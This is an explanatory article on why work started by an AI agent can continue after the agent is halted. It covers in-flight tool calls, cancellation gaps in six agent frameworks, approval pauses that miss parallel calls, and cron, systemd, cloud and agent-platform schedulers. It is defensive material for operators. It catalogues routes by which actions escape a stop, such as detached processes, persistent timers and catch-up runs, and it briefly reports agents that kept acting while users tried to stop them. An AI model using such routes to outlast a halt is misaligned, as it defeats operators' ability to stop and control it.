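# Queued, scheduled and in-flight work that continues after an AI agent is stopped

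## What keeps working after an AI agent is stopped

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can use tools to act on other systems, for example by sending email, paying bills, editing files or starting jobs on remote machines. Stopping the agent ends the loop, but work it has already handed to another system may continue. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) lists the common ways this happens. Before the stop, the agent may have delegated a task to another agent, scheduled a future action or launched a program that runs independently. Lu, who works at CSIRO, the Australian research agency, was writing about tests of advanced models, but an agent in ordinary use can do the same things.

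### The agent, its harness and the halt

A language model only produces text, and a program called the harness turns that text into action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) uses the term for everything a multi-step agent needs between a person (or a schedule) and the company that serves the model: the engine that runs the loop, the tools, the permission checks, the stored conversation and the display.

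To act, the model writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives its input, for example a shell command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the tool call, adds the output to the model's instructions and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call, as Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One run, from the user's message to the closing message, can contain hundreds of tool calls.

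The halt is the end of this loop, after which the model chooses no further actions. It can happen when the task is finished, a person presses Stop, or the agent reaches a limit on steps or spending. Joshi says that once the harness has accepted a stop, no tool should start, no new request should go to the model, open requests for a person's approval should disappear, and helper agents in the same conversation should stop too. These conditions cover only what the harness controls, so a harness could meet all of them while a job it started an hour earlier is still running on another company's servers.

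Work can continue after an agent is stopped because many tool calls only start a job that another system carries out. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a guide for developers who build on its cloud platform, gives the example of a project-management agent that starts a 20-minute automated build-and-test run. The request returns an identification number. The agent stores the number and goes to sleep, and the build service calls the agent's web address when the run has finished. The harness treats the tool call as successfully completed as soon as the number comes back, even though nearly all the work remains to be done.

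Leftover work is anything the agent started or arranged that can still take effect after the agent is stopped. The executor is the system that will carry out that work. In Cloudflare's example the executor is the build service, and in other cases it is a mail provider, a scheduler or a second agent. Work is in flight when the agent has sent or started it but does not yet know the outcome.

How much an operator can still prevent depends on the commit point, the moment after which the sender cannot withdraw an effect by itself. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, gives the examples of handing over an email for delivery and sending the request that captures a payment. Before the commit point, the agent's side can decline to go on. Afterwards, the operator depends on somebody else to honour a cancellation (a request that work stop, which the executor may honour, honour late or ignore) or to repair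 the result with a refund or a correction. According to Khan, operators take a stop to mean that once they see the run as cancelled, no further effect of it will occur. Khan calls this an implied contract because the names of the stop commands and the wording of the documentation suggest it, but no vendor promises it as a formal specification.

### Two conditions for a late effect

A late effect is a change in the outside world that happens after an AI agent is halted. The model makes no choices after the halt, so another system must already hold the instruction in a form it can carry out. The receiving system, such as a bank, mailbox or code repository, normally checks who is calling before it acts, so the request must also carry a password, token or account permission that is valid when it arrives. For example, a nightly job whose password has expired will still start on time, but the receiving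 system will refuse its request.

Stopping an agent does not by itself remove the instructions or authority behind its remaining work. In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) call terminating agents "nontrivial" because an agent may leave outstanding tool calls or tokens that it has delegated to others. They propose that the system cancel in-flight requests, revoke tokens, close sessions and write a final audit record. If a tool call cannot be cancelled, the system would record a compensating action or a repair plan. Lu's shutdown procedure also cancels tasks and schedules and revokes access, then has an independent checker look for running processes, pending tasks and remaining permissions. Both are design proposals, and neither work measures how well its procedure performs.

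Designers often deliberately keep credentials out of the harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that stores the access tokens for many outside tools in a vault. A separate proxy fetches the right token and makes the call, so the harness never receives any credentials. The separation is for security, so that code written by the model cannot read the tokens. A side effect, which Anthropic does not discuss, is that destroying the harness does not invalidate the tokens.

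Work that continues after an agent is stopped may also run under a person's authority. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can save a prompt as a scheduled task that runs on Anthropic's cloud servers, even when the user's laptop is closed. The task's actions in connected services appear under the user's identity, so code changes carry the user's GitHub name and Slack messages come from the user's linked account. GitHub and Slack therefore receive requests from a valid account, regardless of what has happened to the session in which the user set up the task.

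In the same product, whether scheduled work continues depends on where the instruction is held. Anthropic offers two other ways to schedule work, both on the user's own machine. A desktop task needs only the machine to be on, while the other kind also needs an open session. Ending the session stops that second kind but leaves a desktop task running. Switching the machine off stops both but does not affect the cloud task.

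People, as well as software, can carry out an agent's instructions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, covers cases in which an agent kept acting while users were trying to stop it. Each cycle it completed in that time set people and equipment in motion, and the paper notes that stopping the agent afterwards did not recall them. A driver already on the road will usually keep treating the instruction as genuine until somebody calls them.

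### What sets leftover work off

After halting an agent, an operator needs to know what would trigger each remaining piece of work, because the trigger determines where to intervene and how much time there is to do it.

Work that is already running needs no further trigger, and it ends early only if a cancellation reaches it and the program is built to respond. *Nexus* (2026), a paper on a system for running agents' tasks, reports a test in which a twelve-stage job received a cancellation after its third stage. Versions of the job that checked for cancellation before each stage stopped there. Versions without the check completed all twelve stages, eight or nine of them after the system had answered the cancel request. The status on the operator's screen can also be wrong. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in his own harness, the result immediately read "aborted before completion",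 but the command kept running and finished its side effect in all three runs. This test covered only one harness in one mode of use, but it shows that work can continue after it is reported as cancelled.

Other work waits in a message queue until a program called a consumer has spare capacity to take the instructions off and carry them out. An agent may take only moments to fill a queue that the consumer needs minutes or hours to empty, and the consumer doesn't need the agent to be running while it does so.

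Work can also be scheduled for later. Cloudflare's project-management agent schedules a deadline check for 9 a.m. every day and a progress update every 30 minutes, and both repeat until somebody removes them. A one-off timer can be just as persistent if the task it starts sets another timer. In one of Cloudflare's patterns, the agent checks with an outside service whether a video is ready and keeps scheduling new checks until it is, at intervals that grow from one minute to ten.

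Work that waits for an event has no set start time and may begin in a minute or never. The event may be an incoming email, a change in a code repository, or a call to a webhook, which is a web address that one system calls to tell another that something has happened. Claude Code's scheduled tasks can also start this way, and Anthropic notes that a task with no timetable has no next run time to display. Saved instructions and shared memory belong in this category too, since another agent may read them long after the agent that wrote them has stopped. The most awkward case Lu raises is a task triggered by the halt itself. A program monitors a regular signal from the agent and starts the task when the signal stops, so the operator has to disable that task before stopping the agent.

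Finally, the work may be resumed by a durable workflow engine, which is software that records each step of a long process so that the process can resume after a crash. Killing an ordinary program ends its work, but an engine may treat the killing of a process it supervises as a crash and resume it. Whether it does so depends on whether the system's records distinguish a crash from a deliberate stop. Joshi lists a case in which a marker left by a crash survives a later, deliberate stop, so a restart continues work that the person had ended. He tags this case as "believed", meaning that he has reasoned it out or seen it but has not confirmed it with a full test.

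The groups overlap, because a process in a workflow engine may spend most of its time waiting for a set date. Workflow engines still need separate treatment, since ending the running process does not remove the engine's record of the next steps.

### Why platforms build agents to outlast their processes

Agents would be easier to stop if each were a single program on a single machine. Platforms have moved away from that arrangement mainly because agents spend most of their time waiting. According to Cloudflare, an agent typically waits seconds to minutes for a reply from the language model, hours to days for a human approval, and up to months for a scheduled wake-up. On a conventional server the customer pays for idle time, so an agent active 1% of the time costs as much as one that is always active. If 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, about 100 are active at any moment, and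 a platform that can suspend the rest needs computing power only for those 100.

Cloudflare describes the resulting agents as "durable identities, not always-on processes". Each agent is a name with a small database attached. When a request, an email, a call from another program or a scheduled alarm arrives for that name, the platform starts a process, loads the saved state and passes the event to it. The process ends after about two minutes without activity, and a crash or software update can end it at any point. Saved state, schedules and checkpoints of long tasks survive, but variables in memory, short-lived timers and open web requests are lost. When an open request is lost, the agent stops waiting for the answer, but the server at the other end may well have received the request and be acting on it.

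On such a platform, the process routinely disappears, and the next event brings the agent back. Ending an agent for good takes deliberate steps. In Cloudflare's example, the program lists and cancels every schedule, marks the project as complete, and then calls a function that permanently deletes the agent's data and any remaining schedules. For an agent that may be needed again, Cloudflare advises developers to mark it as complete and let it hibernate, which costs nothing while the agent is idle. If the developer doesn't also cancel the schedules, their alarms stay in place, because stored schedules are meant to survive hibernation.

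Reliability is another reason to store an agent's record outside the harness. Anthropic at first kept the conversation record, the harness and the workspace for the model's code in one container, a sealed-off unit of software on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. Its engineers then separated the three, so that if a harness fails, a new one can fetch the record from outside storage and resume from the last event. The change also cut the median delay before a session's first output by roughly 60%, because sessions no longer had to wait for a container they might not need.

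Sharma and Shah explain the general point in terms of operating systems. A process traditionally has a clear start and end, whereas an agent's process may be restarted or moved to another machine while the agent's identity persists. Customers want this because they don't want to lose a week's work when a server fails. But it means that ending the process, long a dependable way to stop a program, no longer ends everything that acts in the agent's name. An operator can therefore halt an agent well before it reaches quiescence, the state in which no leftover work can produce a further effect under its authority.

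### An invoicing agent halted at 09:00:00

The following case is invented. A company uses an agent to handle its invoices, payments and reminders. At 09:00:00 an operator halts it. The harness accepts the command immediately, and the model chooses no further actions. Six pieces of leftover work remain:

- (a) The agent sent a payment request two seconds earlier and has had no answer.
- (b) A cron job, which is a command that a computer's built-in scheduler runs at fixed times, is due daily at 02:00.
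- (c) A queue holds 3,000 payment reminders, and a consumer drains it at 10 a second.
- (d) The mail provider holds an email until 17:00.
- (e) A webhook starts a cloud function, a small program that a cloud provider runs on demand, whenever an invoice falls overdue.
- (f) A workflow began a three-day wait at 08:00 and will then charge a customer a late fee.

The payment request is in flight. The reminders are queued, the cron job and the email are scheduled, and the cloud function will run when an event triggers it. The late fee depends on a workflow engine, which will resume the process when the three days are up. Nobody has yet cancelled any of the six or revoked the credentials they use.

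## Tool calls and delegated tasks already under way

The tool calls under way when an agent is halted may be programs on the same machine, functions inside the harness, or tasks on someone else's servers. Each kind needs a different stop command, and each command can leave work running.

### Programs on the agent's own machine

When an agent runs a shell command, the operating system starts a separate process for it. On Linux and macOS, one program stops another by sending it a signal. The usual first signal is SIGTERM, which requests termination. The receiving program can finish a write, delete its temporary files and exit, but it can also ignore the signal. A program cannot ignore SIGKILL or clean up after receiving it, because the operating system ends the process without running any more of its code.

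Supervising software often sends SIGTERM, waits for a grace period, and then sends SIGKILL to any process still running. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of machines, waits 30 seconds by default. A program that ignores SIGTERM can keep sending emails for that whole time. Sending SIGKILL immediately removes the delay but gives the program no chance to record how far it got.

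A signal sent to one process does not automatically reach its children, so if a harness starts a shell and the shell starts an upload, killing the shell can leave the upload running. Unix-like systems collect related processes into a process group, which another program can signal as a whole. When a user presses Ctrl-C, for example, the terminal sends an interrupt signal to every process in the foreground group. A harness can do the same for tool calls if it starts each command in its own group and records the group's ID.

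On Linux, a program can leave its process group. The setsid command starts a program in a new session with a new process group, and background services routinely detach this way so that they outlast the terminal that started them. A signal to the original process or its group will not reach such a program. Linux also places processes in control groups, and a process stays in its control group when it changes session. Killing everything in the control group therefore stops detached programs too, as does shutting down the whole virtual machine. Both methods still miss a job that the agent asked another service to start outside the group or machine being stopped, such as a container launched by Docker.

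In Joshi's harness, one command kept running after a stop and another after a timeout. The harness reported that the second command had timed out at its three-second limit, but the command still finished its side effect and kept the turn open for 45 seconds. In this harness, at least, killing the engine ended the running command in all three runs, whereas the Stop command had left one running.

A signal also cannot recall a request that has already left the machine. For example, a remote database server may keep working on a long query until it detects that the connection is gone.

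### Cancellation inside a program

Many tools are functions that run inside the harness's own process, so the harness cannot kill one without killing itself. It has to rely on cooperative cancellation, in which it signals the function to stop and the function responds when it reaches a point where it can.

Python's asyncio library lets a single thread (one line of execution within a process) switch between many functions. Each function gives up control at lines marked "await", typically while it waits for a network reply. When the harness cancels a function, Python raises an error at the line where the function is waiting, and the code after that line does not run. Suppose a tool awaits an address lookup and then sends an email. If the cancellation arrives during the lookup, the tool never sends the email.

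Other functions block, meaning they hold their thread until they finish. Frameworks usually run a blocking function on a separate worker thread so that it does not freeze everything else, while the main loop awaits the result. Cancelling the call then ends only the wait. Python has no safe way to kill a thread from outside, so the function continues to its next line and sends the email. By then, the caller has already received the same cancellation error it would have received if the function had stopped.

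The same limit exists in other programming languages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. According to the documentation for MCP's Ruby software kit, a cancelled call leaves its worker thread blocked until the connection returns or the user closes it. According to MCP's guidance for the same kit, a long-running tool on the server has to check for cancellation itself, either by testing a flag in its work loop or by calling a function that raises an error at a safe point.

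JavaScript represents a result that will arrive later as an object called a promise, and it cannot interrupt the work behind a promise once that work has begun. A caller can pass a function an AbortSignal, an object that signals cancellation, but the function has to check for it. Otherwise it will run to its end, even after the caller has received an abort error.

### Cancellation and timeouts in six frameworks

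Khan tested how far these limits affect six open-source frameworks for building agents, five in Python and one in JavaScript. Each probe was a very small workflow of plain functions, with no language model, and only the stop control under test varied. Instead of sending an email or making a payment, the tool added a line to a log, so Khan could see exactly when the effect happened.

Khan fixed the definition of a violation before each run. A cancellation failed if the effect happened after the caller saw the run as cancelled, and a timeout failed if the effect happened after the caller received a timeout report. Leaving out the model made the outcomes repeatable, and every verdict was the same in at least three separate environments. The table gives the results for the versions Khan tested.

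| Framework | Worker-thread tool after cancellation | Pure-async tool after cancellation | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Acted | Stopped | Acted |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Acted | No result | Stopped |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Acted | Stopped | Acted |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Acted | Stopped | Async tool stopped; framework rejects timeouts on blocking tools |
| CrewAI | Acted | No result | Tool acted before the late timeout error |
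| LangGraph.js | Not applicable | Acted | Acted |

In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a worker thread still acted after the caller had observed the cancellation. Tools written purely with asyncio stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested them, but LangGraph.js failed even with async tools. A developer can therefore lose clean cancellation by moving a tool to a worker thread, for example because a database library offers only blocking calls, even though the stop command and the error it returns are the same as before.

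The frameworks differed more on timeouts. OpenAI's framework raises an error when a developer tries to attach its built-in timeout to a blocking tool, so the unsafe combination never runs. CrewAI delivers its timeout error only after the overdue work has finished, so the caller waits past the deadline and the work still takes effect. The tested versions of LangGraph for Python and Microsoft's framework had no built-in timeout for a run, so Khan set a deadline with Python's own functions. He takes the differences as evidence that framework developers can avoid these failures.

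Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in *AIRLOCK*, which compares the native stop controls of seven frameworks and protocols using documentation and published code rather than probes. In OpenAI's SDK, async tools stop at their next await, but blocking tools do not stop. AutoGen, an older Microsoft framework, kills the processes it runs code in but lets blocking tools and the current message finish. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message carry on. The only forced stop the researchers found was killing a process.

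Zhan and colleagues found no stop or cancel command in CrewAI, only limits on time and iterations. Khan's cancellation result for CrewAI therefore presumably comes from cancelling the run with Python's own tools.

Khan, an independent researcher, is the sole author of this preprint and also wrote SoundGate, the remedy it proposes. The probes show that a late effect can happen and how, but not how often it happens in use. He left out closed, hosted agent services because he could not instrument them. Still, a programmer would expect the results for worker threads and promises from the rules of the two languages, so they need less independent support than a surprising finding would.

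### Actions that run during an approval pause

An approval gate is a temporary stop in which the framework pauses until a person approves or rejects a sensitive action the agent has proposed. Khan found that the pause often covers only part of the run, a failure he calls a sibling leak.

Pausing one tool call for approval can leave others running, because a model can issue several calls in one turn. Suppose an agent processing an employee's departure issues two calls together, one to delete the employee's account and one to email the whole staff. The deletion needs a manager's approval, so the framework pauses it, but the email call runs in parallel while the manager is still reading the request. Rejecting the deletion doesn't bring the email back, even if the manager would have objected to both.

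In all five frameworks that offer approval before an action, some actions could run without that approval. The sixth, CrewAI, offers review only after a tool has run, so it has no approval step to bypass.

The parallel action finishes within the same step that triggers the pause, so a faster human decision would not prevent it. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find out which effects still happen during a pause. All 577 effects that ran parallel to the gate in its own step did. None of the 331 parallel effects in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 effects that came after the gate on its own path. An operator who pauses an agent while deciding whether to halt it should therefore check what else was in the last batch of tool calls.

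Khan then ran a live test with four language models in LangGraph. Each model attempted each of three tasks 100 times, and 215 of the 1,200 runs leaked. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26, while DeepSeek's chat model never leaked. When SoundGate checked each action, none of the 1,200 runs leaked.

Every time a model issued the calls together, the parallel action ran during the pause. The 215 runs therefore measure how often these models bundle their calls on three tasks that Khan selected as likely to cause bundling. In 431 tool-using turns on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks written by others, the two models he tested mostly acted one step at a time. But when he gave GPT-4o five jobs that each needed two separate actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it issued both in one turn in all 500 runs. The bundling rate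 depends heavily on the task and may also differ in newer models. Until the frameworks change, though, the same leak will occur with any model that bundles its calls.

Khan searched the frameworks' public bug trackers to see whether such failures occur outside his own tests, and found 13 incidents. Only two concern cancellation. In one, part of a LangGraph workflow did not stop when Python raised the cancellation error. In the other, a LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or had timed out. Khan's probe of LlamaIndex had reproduced this failure. Six other incidents concern frameworks that repeated actions when they resumed a run.

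The remaining five concern parallel approval requests, and no user in them reported that an action went ahead while they were deciding. Khan suggests that such users may never learn that the action came before their rejection. He treats the 13 cases as a minimum and derives no rate from them. The trackers also contain less specific complaints from users who asked how to stop a running agent at all or found that a cancellation had not reached the deepest active agent.

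### Tasks on other servers and with other agents

The current revision of MCP, a protocol Anthropic introduced, dates from 28 July 2026. Under its timeout rule, a client that has waited too long for a tool should cancel the request and stop waiting. If the tool server runs on the same machine and exchanges text directly with the client, the client sends a cancellation notice with the request's identification number. If they communicate over the web, the client cancels by closing the response stream. Killing a harness abruptly can therefore cancel its open web requests, because the connections close with it. For the same reason, the server can treat a network failure as a deliberate cancellation.

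How a server responds when the client disconnects depends on its software. With the Model Context Protocol's C# SDK, a server without sessions signals the tool's handler to cancel when the client disconnects, while a server with sessions sends that signal when the session ends. In both cases, the tool's code still has to act on the signal.

The July revision of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, according to its *Key Changes* (2026). A server that needs to remember something between calls now issues an identifier, which the client passes back as an ordinary argument. Operators therefore cannot end everything an agent has started on a server by closing a protocol-level session. They need the identifier for each piece of work, so the harness must have stored these identifiers.

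The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not guarantee that cancelled work stops. Under *Cancellation* (2025), part of the protocol's previous revision, the receiver of a cancellation notice should stop processing but may ignore the notice, for instance when the work has already finished. Zhan and colleagues quote the July 2026 revision as stating that the receiver "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

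The Model Context Protocol (MCP) handles long jobs through a feature called tasks, which its *Tasks* (2025) defines as "durable state machines". The server keeps a record of the job, and the client returns later to ask for its status and result. Under the 2025 rules, the client had to cancel a task with a dedicated request, because the ordinary cancellation notice did not apply to tasks. Tasks were experimental then, and MCP's *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* made them an extension to the core protocol.

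Agents that delegate to other agents often use Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for communication between systems from different vendors. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls these systems "potentially opaque". They cooperate without access to each other's internals, so an agent that delegated a task cannot look inside the other agent to confirm that it has stopped. Zhan and colleagues quote A2A's wording on cancellation, which is that the receiving side attempts it, "but success is not guaranteed". The protocol has no command that cancels everything, so an operator must list the tasks on each server and cancel them one at a time.

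According to Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for cancelling A2A tasks on Google's service, a client should expect no more updates about a task if the agent supports cancellation. The lack of updates is weak evidence that the agent has stopped work, because it may only have stopped reporting. Even if it has stopped work, an order it placed before the cancellation will go ahead.

The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, gives the caller slightly more information. Its request-level cancellation, which became stable in June 2026, is also optional, but the receiver can answer with a valid partial result instead of a standard "cancelled" error (Agent Client Protocol, *request cancellation stabilized*, 2026). A partial result at least shows the operator that some of the work took place.

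A cancellation can also get lost in a chain of delegation. If the halted agent gave a task to a second agent and the second passed part of it to a third, the third receives the cancellation only if the second forwards it. None of the seven systems that Zhan and colleagues compared tracks which other agents have used an agent's output, so the operator cannot rely on the framework to find those agents.

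### Stop rules for the harness

A harness can at least make sure it starts nothing new after a stop. Joshi's catalogue of design decisions includes how often the harness checks for a stop. If it checks only once per step, it can still start a tool after the stop, because a single step may start several. Checking before every tool start and every request to the model prevents this. The catalogue also covers how the stop is sent. A keystroke or signal carries no reason, while a structured message can go ahead of other queued messages and name the person who gave the order.

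Joshi also lists cases in which a stop that looks correct can fail. If an approval request is still on screen, a late click on Allow runs the step after the stop. If the stop arrives while the harness is waiting to retry a failed request, the harness may treat it as another failure. A run can also end between taking its lock file and installing its signal handler, which leaves the command running and the lock in place. In Joshi's design, a stop kills the current turn's processes but not background commands from earlier turns, which an operator has to end separately.

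The harness must also keep an accurate record, because a person may later resume the conversation and the model will act on that record. If the record marks an interrupted email as "did not run", the model may send it again. Joshi recommends different wording for a call that never started and a call that started but did not finish. He also gives an example of the opposite error, in which a stop closes an approval request and the model later reads that the user denied the request and that it should not retry.

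Joshi's test for stopping uses a scripted substitute for the model provider, which can hold a request open as long as needed. The tester stops the run before a request goes out, while a reply is arriving, while an approval is open, during a slow add-on script, in the middle of a tool call and during a wait before a retry. Joshi repeats the approval and add-on cases thirty times because a timing-dependent fault may not appear on the first attempt. The test orders requests by sequence number because two events in the same millisecond would have equal timestamps. At the end, it checks that no child process is left.

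Joshi's own harness passed its tests for blocking new tools and requests, closing approvals and stopping helper agents. It failed two other rules in the mode that handles a single command and exits. The interrupted command ran to its end, and the harness then exited with code 0, which by convention means success, so a script supervising the harness would have recorded a normal run. One stop test also failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi found no cause. He built and graded the harness himself, without a second rater, so these results are most useful as a list of faults to look for elsewhere.

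### The payment sent at 08:59:58

In the invoicing example, the agent sent a payment request two seconds before the halt and had received no answer (item (a)). Without an answer, the operator cannot tell whether the request failed to reach the payment provider, or whether the provider refused it, is still processing it, or made the payment but the confirmation got lost. Killing the harness closes the connection but does not resolve the payment's status. If the provider made the payment at 09:00:01, the money moved after the halt and the confirmation went to a connection that no longer existed.

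Sending a new payment could therefore pay the same invoice twice. To avoid this, the operator needs a unique request key, which many payment companies call an idempotency key. The harness attaches it to the payment so that the provider can recognise a repeat of the same request. The harness must choose and save the key before sending the payment, because a key created after the halt would not match the original request. This is consistent with Joshi's rule for crashes, under which the harness logs any call with side effects before the tool starts and marks any call without a result "outcome unknown, check before repeating".

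Khan describes three ways to produce the key. A developer can name it after the action, for example "refund" followed by the order number, or compute it from the call's arguments. Both methods give the same key if the framework runs the call again. The developer can also use the identifier that the framework assigns to each call, but some frameworks may assign a new one on a second run, and the provider would then treat the repeat as a new payment. If the key is too broad and two invoices share it, the provider treats the second payment as a repeat of the first and never sends it.

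The operator looks up the payment's status with the key, or with an invoice reference that the harness sent alongside it if the provider searches by reference. The next step depends on the answer:

- **Completed:** the operator records the payment. If it was a mistake, only a refund or the recipient's cooperation can reverse it.
- **Refused:** no money has moved, and the operator can decide afresh whether to pay.
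- **Pending:** the operator can request a cancellation if the provider offers one, and has to keep checking until the status is final.
- **No record:** the request may still be on its way, for example in a company gateway that retries failed connections. The operator waits for longer than those retries can last and then checks again.

If the operator still wants the payment made after these checks, they send it again with the same key. Resending just to check is risky because, if the original request never arrived, the second one makes the payment, possibly the one the operator halted the agent to prevent. Providers may also discard keys after a time, and a later request with the same key then counts as new. The status check requires a credential that can still read payments after the stop, and a person or a separate program to run it.

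## Scheduled jobs and timers

After a halt, the operator has from a minute to several months to stop a scheduled job, whereas it may already be too late to stop a payment sent two seconds before the halt. The operator first has to find the job in the records of a scheduler, a program or service that starts work at set times.

### How a cron job outlives the agent

Cron is the traditional scheduler on Linux and other Unix-like systems. An agent that can run shell commands can create a cron job in a single tool call:

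1. The agent runs the crontab command, which adds a line to a file (also called a crontab) belonging to the agent's user account. A line that begins `0 2 * * *` runs its command at 02:00 every day.
2. The crontab command exits, and the harness records a successful tool call. No process is left running.
3. The cron daemon, a background program that the operating system started at boot, checks every crontab once a minute.
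4. At 02:00 the daemon starts a shell under the account that owns the crontab, and the shell runs the command.

The cron daemon starts the job's shell, so the shell is not in the agent's process tree, process group or control group. Killing all three at 09:00 doesn't stop a job scheduled for 02:00 the next morning. Switching off the daemon's machine prevents the run, but the crontab remains on disk, so later runs can still start once the machine is back on.

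Cron starts jobs with only a few environment variables, so a job that relied on a password held in the agent's session will fail, while one that reads its password from a file can still work. Unix-like systems also have the "at" command, which runs a job once at a set time. These jobs are kept in a separate queue, so an operator who checks only the crontabs will miss them.

### Timers in systemd, cloud services and code repositories

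Most Linux systems also run systemd, the program that starts and supervises background services. A systemd timer consists of a timer file, which sets the time, and a service file, which names the command. Cloud companies sell schedulers, such as Amazon's EventBridge Scheduler, that call a program or web address on a timetable. Code-hosting sites can also run commands on a timetable. In GitHub Actions, a file in the repository can contain the timetable and the commands, which GitHub runs on its own machines.

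| Scheduler | Where the entry lives | Whose identity the job uses | How to list entries | How to disable or delete one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cron | A crontab for each user, plus system files such as those in /etc/cron.d | The crontab's owner, or the user named in the system file | `crontab -l` for each user, then read the system files | Comment out or delete the line |
| systemd timer | A timer file and a service file, for the whole system or for one user | The user named in the service file (root if none), or the owner of a user timer | `systemctl list-timers --all`, repeated with `--user` for each user | `systemctl disable --now` on the timer, then delete both files |
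| Cloud scheduler | The provider's database, under one customer account and usually one region | A role or service account attached to the schedule | The provider's console or programming interface, region by region | Disable or delete it in the same place |
| GitHub Actions | A workflow file on the repository's default branch | A token that GitHub issues for each run, plus any secrets stored for the repository | The repository's Actions page | Disable the workflow there, or delete the file from the default branch |

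A systemd timer that is stopped but not disabled starts again at the next boot, and neither stopping nor disabling it ends a job it has already started. Deleting a GitHub workflow file on a side branch doesn't stop its scheduled runs, because GitHub reads the schedule from the default branch. GitHub disables scheduled workflows in public repositories after 60 days without activity, but a scheduled job that commits changes can keep the repository active.

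Large companies often use a central scheduler to start jobs on many machines, and stopping the scheduler can leave some of those jobs running. Hitachi's scheduler, JP1/AJS3, kills active jobs by default when an administrator stops its services, but jobs on other hosts continue, according to Hitachi's *Stopping JP1/AJS3 services and job execution control*. The alternative setting waits for every job to finish, including those on other hosts, so stopping can take as long as the longest job.

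### Missed runs and catch-up

Plain cron skips any run that comes due while the machine is off. Many Linux systems also have anacron, which records when each daily, weekly or monthly job last ran. It runs overdue jobs after the machine starts, so switching the machine off only postpones them.

A systemd timer behaves the same way if its file contains the line `Persistent=true`. systemd then saves the time of the job's last run. When the timer becomes active again, systemd starts the job immediately if a run fell due while the machine was off or the timer was stopped by an operator. Restarting a stopped timer just to examine it can therefore start the job.

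Claude's desktop app also catches up on missed runs. When the app opens or the computer wakes, the app checks whether each local task missed a run in the last seven days and starts one run for the most recent missed time, so a daily task that missed six days runs once. Anthropic warns that a task set for 9 a.m. might run at 11 p.m. if the computer was asleep all day, and suggests writing a time limit into the prompt.

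Cutting off a task's access can postpone it too. If the GitHub connection for one of Anthropic's cloud tasks is missing when a run is due, the task skips runs for up to 72 hours. If the user reconnects GitHub within that time, perhaps for an unrelated reason, Anthropic's service resumes the task automatically. After 72 hours without a connection, the task turns off until the user turns it back on.

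### Timers that wake the agent itself

A cron job usually runs a fixed command, so an operator can read the entry and know roughly what will happen. Schedulers on agent platforms start the model again with a saved prompt, and the model then chooses new actions. If the timer fires after an operator has stopped the agent, it undoes the stop. The operator can learn the purpose of the run from the saved prompt, but not which tools the model will call.

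On Cloudflare's platform, an agent that wakes for a stored schedule can do anything a user's message could make it do, including sending email and querying databases. Cancelling a schedule may not be permanent. The sample code in Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks* sets up a daily job in the function that runs whenever the agent starts. Repeating the call doesn't create duplicates, but if an operator cancels the job and a later request wakes the agent, the function will create the job again. Deleting the agent's data would not prevent this if a later request starts a new agent under the same name, so the operator also has to change the code or block the requests.

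OpenClaw is an open-source program for running a personal agent on one's own machine or server. Its heartbeat starts a model turn every 30 minutes by default to check whether anything needs attention. Its cron jobs, now called automations, start the model or run a command at set times. Both depend on the Gateway, a long-running process that connects the model to chat apps and tools. Stopping the Gateway halts all the schedules, but OpenClaw's *How automations work* says that they persist in a database through restarts, so they resume when the Gateway starts again.

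By default, the restarted Gateway also catches up on recurring jobs it missed. It delays overdue jobs that call the model until after startup, which gives the operator a short time to intervene. With a setting described in OpenClaw's *Manage automations*, the Gateway skips missed recurring jobs but still catches up on one-off jobs. To restart the Gateway without triggering any jobs, an operator can first disable its scheduler with `cron.enabled: false`. The command that lists jobs shows only enabled ones unless the operator adds `--all`, so it is easy to overlook a disabled job that anyone could switch back on.

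An interrupted one-off job presents the same problem as the unanswered payment. OpenClaw records each attempt to deliver a message before sending it. After a restart, it runs the job again only if the record proves that delivery had not begun. Otherwise it leaves the job disabled and marks the delivery "Unknown", so a person can check with the recipient. This protects against sending duplicate messages but not against repeating other actions, such as moving a file or paying a bill.

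### Closing a session or deleting a chat

Many users will try to stop an agent's scheduled work by getting rid of the conversation where they set it up. Whether this works depends on the product.

In OpenClaw, archiving a session disables every automation bound to it, and restoring the session leaves them disabled. Deleting a conversation may not stop the jobs that post to it, since OpenClaw reports a delivery failure when a job tries to post its result to a deleted conversation. Once started, a scheduled run also continues independently of the conversation that created it, so cancelling the agent's current reply does not cancel the run.

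According to the trade news site CMOtech, deleting a ChatGPT conversation pauses any scheduled task tied to it, while deleting the task leaves the conversation in place. A paused task still exists, and OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* tells users to delete a chat's tasks, including paused ones, before locking the chat. The most dependable check is the Scheduled tab, where users can see which tasks are active or paused and when each will next run, and can delete them. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has scheduled jobs that work on a particular project, which OpenAI's *Automations* calls project-scoped. These jobs run only if the app is running and the project is on the computer's disk.

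Claude Code's session tasks normally end with the session, but Anthropic describes two ways they can continue. A user can move the session to the background, where repeating tasks started with the /loop command keep running without a terminal. In a background session, pressing Ctrl+C twice disconnects the user but leaves a waiting loop active, unless the user first presses Esc to stop it. A user can also resume a closed session, which restores most unexpired tasks, but these do not catch up on missed runs.

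Claude's local desktop tasks can run without an open session, but only while the desktop app is open. Deleting a task leaves its prompt in a folder on disk, but that folder doesn't contain the schedule.

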